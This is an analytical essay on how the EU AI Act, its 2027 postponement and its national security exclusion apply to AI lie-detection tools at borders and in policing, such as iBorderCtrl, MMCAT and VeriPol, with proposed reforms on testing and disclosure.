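The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, had been in force for less than three months when Spain's police stopped using VeriPol in October 2024. It has specific rules for lie detection software. If a consortium repeated iBorderCtrl today, these rules would apply from its first pilot at a working border crossing. The strictest duties fall on whoever sells or uses the finished tool, but the EU has postponed most of those duties until December 2027.

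### Research, pilots and first use

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research (Article 2(6)), or to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service (Article 2(8)). Recital 25, in the Act's preamble, justifies these exemptions by the need to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. It adds that researchers must still follow recognised ethical standards and other EU law.

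Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(57) defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. Its aim must be to gather reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For the projects in this field, the rules would probably work out as follows:

| Stage | Example | Rule |
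|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | The suitcase experiment behind iBorderCtrl | Exempt under Article 2(8) |
| Trial in a simulated setting | Volunteers with role cards, as in MMCAT's Polish pilot | Probably exempt under Article 2(8) |
| Trial in real-world conditions | Volunteers at a working crossing, as in iBorderCtrl | Approval and safeguards under Article 60 |
| Sale or first use | A border force installs the tool | Requirements in Articles 8 to 15, conformity check under Article 43, registration under Article 49 |
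| Daily use | Guards question travellers with it | Users' duties in Articles 26 and 27, monitoring and incident reports by the seller under Articles 72 and 73 |

Article 60 sets the conditions for real-world tests outside a regulatory sandbox, which is a testing scheme that a public authority supervises:

- The developer submits a test plan to the national market surveillance authority and needs its approval. Silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless national law rules that out.
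- The test lasts at most six months, with a possible extension of another six.
- Participants give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Tests for law enforcement can do without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must have no negative effect on the people concerned, and the tester must delete their data.
- The people running the test must be able to disregard or reverse whatever the system recommends.

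For police and border tools, the supervising authority is the data protection authority or a similarly independent body. This improves on Horizon 2020, under which nobody outside the research programme had to approve a pilot plan as such. An authority could object to a plan that collects only guards' opinions, because opinions do not show whether a system meets the Act's requirements. But the Act does not require it to refuse, and an overworked authority can let the 30 days pass without responding.

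Frontex's 2025 drone trial on the Bulgarian-Turkish border, which filmed people who had not volunteered, would be hard to fit into Article 60.

Article 60 has applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not apply to police and border tools until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether a border pilot in 2027 needs approval.

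### High-risk, but not banned

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. Point 6(b) covers "polygraphs or similar tools" for law enforcement, and point 7(a) covers them for migration, asylum and border authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, discusses the scope of these entries.

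One of the Commission's examples closely resembles MMCAT. In the example, a system analyses what a traveller says and does during an airport interview and gives the officer an extra indicator of credibility. The Commission classes this as high-risk even though the officer makes the decision, because officers may rely too much on the output. TNO's objection to the name "lie detector" would therefore not have taken MMCAT out of the category.

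The draft also closes two possible loopholes. Providers, the Act's term for those who develop a system and market it or put it into service, can normally exempt a system that only does narrow or preparatory work, but a credibility indicator does not qualify. Providers also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless, because the Commission assesses the combination. In iBorderCtrl's case, that assessment would have included the program that merged the deception score with the passport checks. Software that only transcribes or translates an interview stays outside point 7(a).

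The tools discussed so far would probably fall into these classes if somebody offered them in the EU today:

| Tool | Probable class |
|---|---|
| iBorderCtrl's lie detector | High-risk under point 7(a), possibly also as emotion recognition under point 1(c) |
| MMCAT | High-risk under points 7(a) and 1(c) |
| VeriPol | High-risk under point 6(b), or under 6(c), which covers the reliability of evidence |
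| Chicago's Strategic Subject List | High-risk under points 6(a) and 6(d), which cover the risk of becoming a victim or offender, unless the ban in Article 5(1)(d) applies |

Article 5(1)(d) bans predictions, based solely on profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The European Commission thinks this ban may also cover tools that infer "criminal intent" from a traveller's gaze or speech. The difference between detecting a lie about the past and predicting a future crime could matter a great deal to a company deciding how to describe its product.

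Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers a border force's use of such software on its own guards, but not on travellers. Internet Policy Review's *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI* relays a complaint that the Act's bans do not apply to migration authorities. That is true in effect for emotion recognition but too broad as a general claim, since the Commission's draft applies Article 5 to border authorities whenever its conditions are met.

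The Luxembourg legal scholar Niovi Vavoula argues in *Regulating AI at Europe's Borders* (2024), an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, that the EU should have banned all emotion recognition, including lie detectors that infer emotions. She reasons that people in different cultures express emotions differently, that facial expressions have no link to inner states, and that the software will reinforce suspicion of foreigners. The second claim is stronger than the research supports, since combinations of nonverbal cues do somewhat better than chance. Her case does not depend on that claim, because even a weak link is a poor reason to detain somebody.

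A ban on use would leave laboratory research free under Article 2, and the EU could lift the ban if the research succeeded. This is a reply to supporters of the present rule who argue that a ban would also keep out a better tool invented later.

High-risk status does not make a tool lawful. Recital 63 states this expressly and names polygraphs as an example. A border force would still need a legal basis for using a lie detector on travellers, and iBorderCtrl's partners knew they lacked one.

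### What a provider must prove, and to whom

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy for its purpose, and the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum accuracy. A company could declare that its lie detector is right 60% of the time and argue that this is appropriate for a tool that only advises a guard.

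Articles 9 and 10 are more demanding. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. Silent Talker's developers adjusted their cut-off scores on the same data they used to report their results, which would be hard to defend under this rule. Article 10 requires data that represent the people on whom authorities will use the system. The developers' small, mostly white European sample does not represent travellers at the EU's borders. A conscientious check could therefore stop such a tool without settling whether lies show in the face.

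The user, usually a public authority, also has duties. Under Article 26, it must assign trained staff to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell people that it is using the system on them, though different rules apply to criminal investigations. Under Article 27, a public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the output significantly affects them. This would be an improvement on iBorderCtrl, where a journalist who tested the system saw her results only after making a data protection request.

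For most police and border systems, the provider checks compliance itself. Article 43(2) prescribes "internal control", in which the provider examines its own documents and declares that the system conforms. A text tool like VeriPol would normally go through this procedure. Vavoula objects that internal control gives providers too much discretion and weakens accountability.

A tool that reads faces may face a stricter check if it also counts as emotion recognition, which Article 3(39) defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. In a draft, the European Commission expects an outside assessment of such tools, but Article 43(1) of the Act still lets the provider assess its own tool if it has fully applied the EU's official technical standards. Those standards are late, and without them an outside body must examine the provider's documents and can demand further tests or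 run its own. For police, immigration and asylum authorities, that body is the market surveillance authority.

This gives developers an incentive to have their software produce a "deception" score directly instead of a "stress" reading. A stress reading may require an outsider's approval, but a developer might avoid that requirement for a deception score by claiming that deception is neither an emotion nor an intention. The deception score is the more dangerous output, since a guard can take it for a verdict.

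Providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database, and so must public authorities that use them. Most entries will be open to everyone, but Article 49(4) puts those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a non-public section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. A journalist could not use the database to find out which police forces use a successor to VeriPol. Vavoula points out that these entries may also omit a description of the training data and the summary of the fundamental rights assessment.

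The register could publish a lie detector's name, user and accuracy without helping anyone to beat it. The authority normally has to tell interviewees about the tool, so its existence is no secret from them. Secrecy is easier to justify for an entry that reveals how a smuggler might avoid a check.

### The postponement to December 2027

These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment did not postpone the Article 5 bans on emotion recognition at work and on crime prediction from profiling, which have applied since February 2025.

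The delay is longer for tools already on the market. Under Article 111(2), a system sold or put into service before December 2027 stays outside the Act's high-risk rules until its provider significantly changes its design. If public authorities are the intended users, the provider and the users must comply by 2 August 2030. According to the amendment's preamble, one sale is enough to protect a whole model. A company that sells a lie detector to a single border force in November 2027 could then sell the same version to every other force in the EU for another 32 months without meeting the requirements. A significant improvement to the software would end this grace period, so the company would have a reason not to improve it.

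AI components of the EU's large migration databases have even longer to comply. Vavoula notes that those in use before August 2027 have until the end of 2030.

No developer is known to have a lie detector ready for a European border force, so this is more a reason for caution in 2027 than a sign that many such tools will soon arrive. Data protection law and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also apply in the meantime, but neither contains specific rules for testing a lie detector's accuracy before use.

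### The national security exclusion

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not cover AI systems that are marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". TNO has suggested that this may exempt some border uses. It reasons that border checks also serve national security, so the Act perhaps does not restrict AI in those checks, but perhaps does apply once screening has established that a traveller is no danger to national security. TNO presents this as the reasoning of the TRESSPASS project, from when the Act was still in preparation, and hedges each step.

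The word "exclusively" is a serious obstacle to exempting border checks on national security grounds. Border guards look for forged passports, smuggled goods and people without visas as well as terrorists, and TNO itself writes that irregular migration is not generally a threat to national security. If this mix of purposes were enough to exempt border checks, point 7(a), on lie detectors for border authorities, would cover almost nothing.

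In the project's concept, guards would have used MMCAT only against serious threats, which brings it closer to qualifying for the exclusion. But TNO counts organised crime as a serious threat, and fighting crime is police work. Under the European Commission's draft, a system meant for both police and intelligence services is high-risk, although the intelligence services do not have the duties of users under the Act. Only a system meant solely for intelligence work outside law enforcement is completely excluded.

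In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), also on Verfassungsblog, Plixavra Vogiatzoglou writes that negotiators settled the exception in the final stages of talks on the Act, which was after TRESSPASS had ended. She argues that it may conflict with earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In La Quadrature du Net, a 2020 case about telecoms data, the court limited the national security exception to state activities that don't involve private companies. It also distinguished threats that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism, from the general risk of serious crime.

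The court might not extend its ruling on telecoms firms, which the state orders to hand over data, to a company that chooses to sell an interview tool. The distinction between terrorism and crime damages TNO's argument more, because guards seldom know at the start of an interview which of the two they are dealing with.

Vogiatzoglou also doubts that companies would profit from the exclusion. A company that wanted to use it while also selling to police would need two versions of its product, one of which complied with the Act. Data protection and human rights law could still apply to the other version.

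TNO adds that others have since written about the subject, and cites Vavoula's article. The article does not support the argument, because Vavoula does not discuss the exclusion there and wants stricter rules for lie detectors at borders.

The AI Act's national security exemption, Article 2(3), leaves a narrow loophole. The exemption applies regardless of which body does the work, so a government could buy a tool solely for questioning suspected terrorists and let border guards operate it. EU countries have no common definition of national security, and some may stretch the term. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, warn that the term is loose enough for states to bypass fundamental rights. *The AI Act isn't enough*, from EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, calls on Slovenia to define national security uses narrowly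 in its own law. This would be worth doing in every EU country, since a court may take years to settle what the term covers.

### The civil-use rule and the next programme

The national security exclusion applies when somebody markets or uses a tool, while Horizon's rule on civil research applies earlier, when the EU decides what to fund. Horizon 2020 required research to focus exclusively on civil applications, and the same principle governs security research under Horizon Europe. Civil applications include police work, border checks and counter-terrorism.

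Dual-use technology makes the rule hard to apply. A drone that finds people crossing a river at night can also find soldiers. The Commission looks mainly at a project's purpose and activities, which is why it saw no breach when ROBORDER's researchers presented their system to future naval officers. This approach also lets a government pass civil research to its armed forces later, as Greece expects to do with REACTION's technology. A stricter rule that barred any result an army might want would exclude most work on cameras, radio and navigation.

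In a 2024 white paper, the Commission set out three options: keep the existing arrangement with improvements, drop the exclusive civil focus in parts of the next programme, or create a separate fund for dual-use research. Its 2025 proposal for 2028–2034 would give dual-use research more room. The governments were still negotiating their text on it in June 2026.

Supporters of changing the civil-only rule argue that separate civil and military programmes fund similar technology twice. The change would probably increase secrecy, because military partners have stronger reasons to withhold results. iBorderCtrl was already difficult to examine as a purely civil project. However, the current rule does not keep out weak science, because a lie detector for border guards satisfies it whether or not the software can detect lies.

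### Remedies and the objections to them

Neither the funding rules nor the Act requires proof that a tool measures what its developers claim it measures. An obvious reform is to require that proof before a pilot. The partners would have to show that the tool beats chance by a useful margin on people whose data was not used to train it.

The main objection, that research exists to test unproven ideas, is a good defence of a laboratory experiment but a poor one of the MMCAT pilots. TNO makes the case well, arguing that scientists should look critically at existing claims, including the claim that something can never work, and that new research can make such claims outdated. It says the TRESSPASS partners narrowed the question to whether a supporting tool might be useful even if an automatic lie detector is not. The MMCAT pilots did not test that narrower claim either.

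A better rule would allow the grant but require the tool to pass a laboratory test before any trial at the border. Some effects may appear only in the field, however, so the test could wrongly end a promising project. The funder could therefore allow a pilot after a disappointing laboratory result, provided that the pilot measured the tool's errors.

Publishing error rates would help every authority that might buy a tool. TNO cites as an obstacle the Commission's guidance for Horizon Europe, which advises classifying reports on how key devices and completed systems perform in simulated environments as EU restricted information. TNO assumes that the Horizon 2020 guidance was about the same. Such secrecy makes sense for a radar, because an enemy who knows its detection range can stay outside it. That reason does not apply to a lie detector's false positive rate, so the Commission could keep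 the guidance but exempt such rates for tools that judge people.

A published rate can also mislead. Suppose one tool wrongly flags two of 20 truthful volunteers and another 90 of 600. The first tool's measured rate is lower, at 10% against 15%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, while the second's is probably between 12% and 18%. The rate would have to appear with the number of people tested, who they were and how they differed from real travellers.

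Independent evaluation would address the problem of developers assessing their own tools. The usual objections are cost and delay. As a rough guide, paying 600 volunteers €50 each would cost €30,000, and employing three researchers for six months at €8,000 a month each would cost €144,000. The total, €174,000, is just under 4% of iBorderCtrl's grant. It may be harder to find evaluators who know the subject but have no stake in it, because the field is small and the same institutes often apply for the same grants.

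A further limit is that police can respond to an evaluation by pointing to a newer version of the tool, as Chicago's police did after RAND evaluated their list. An evaluation therefore needs a consequence, such as making the next payment depend on handing over the current version for testing. The payment should not depend on a good result, because that would give researchers a reason to hide bad ones.

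After the grant, the EU could forbid partners to sell a component that judges people until an independent test of it has been published. The Commission treats deployment as separate from research. In the answer to Parliament that Bonini reports, commissioner Magnus Brunner added that the research money helps authorities carry out their duties under the Schengen Borders Code, the EU's law on border checks.

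Research can legitimately inform a change in the law, so the more sensible grant condition is that partners disclose any missing legal basis at the start and do not use the grant to lobby for one. A condition that funded only pilots of uses the code already allows would follow from that answer, but it would have blocked TRESSPASS, whose call asked for lighter checks that the code did not permit, along with the ethics reports that explained the problem.

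A company that objects to a grant's ban on sales can develop the same tool privately, without an ethics review or an entry on CORDIS. Grant obligations also expire after a few years. A separate company for iBorderCtrl's lie detector already existed before the project ended, so a condition on the project's results might not have covered the older software it was built on.

Conditions on purchases would be harder to avoid. The Commission could refuse to let the EU's border fund pay for any tool that rates people unless its error rate has been independently measured. Governments can answer that security is their responsibility, and they could still buy the tool with their own money. They would then have to pay the full price and explain to their parliaments why they bought a product that had failed to qualify for a subsidy.
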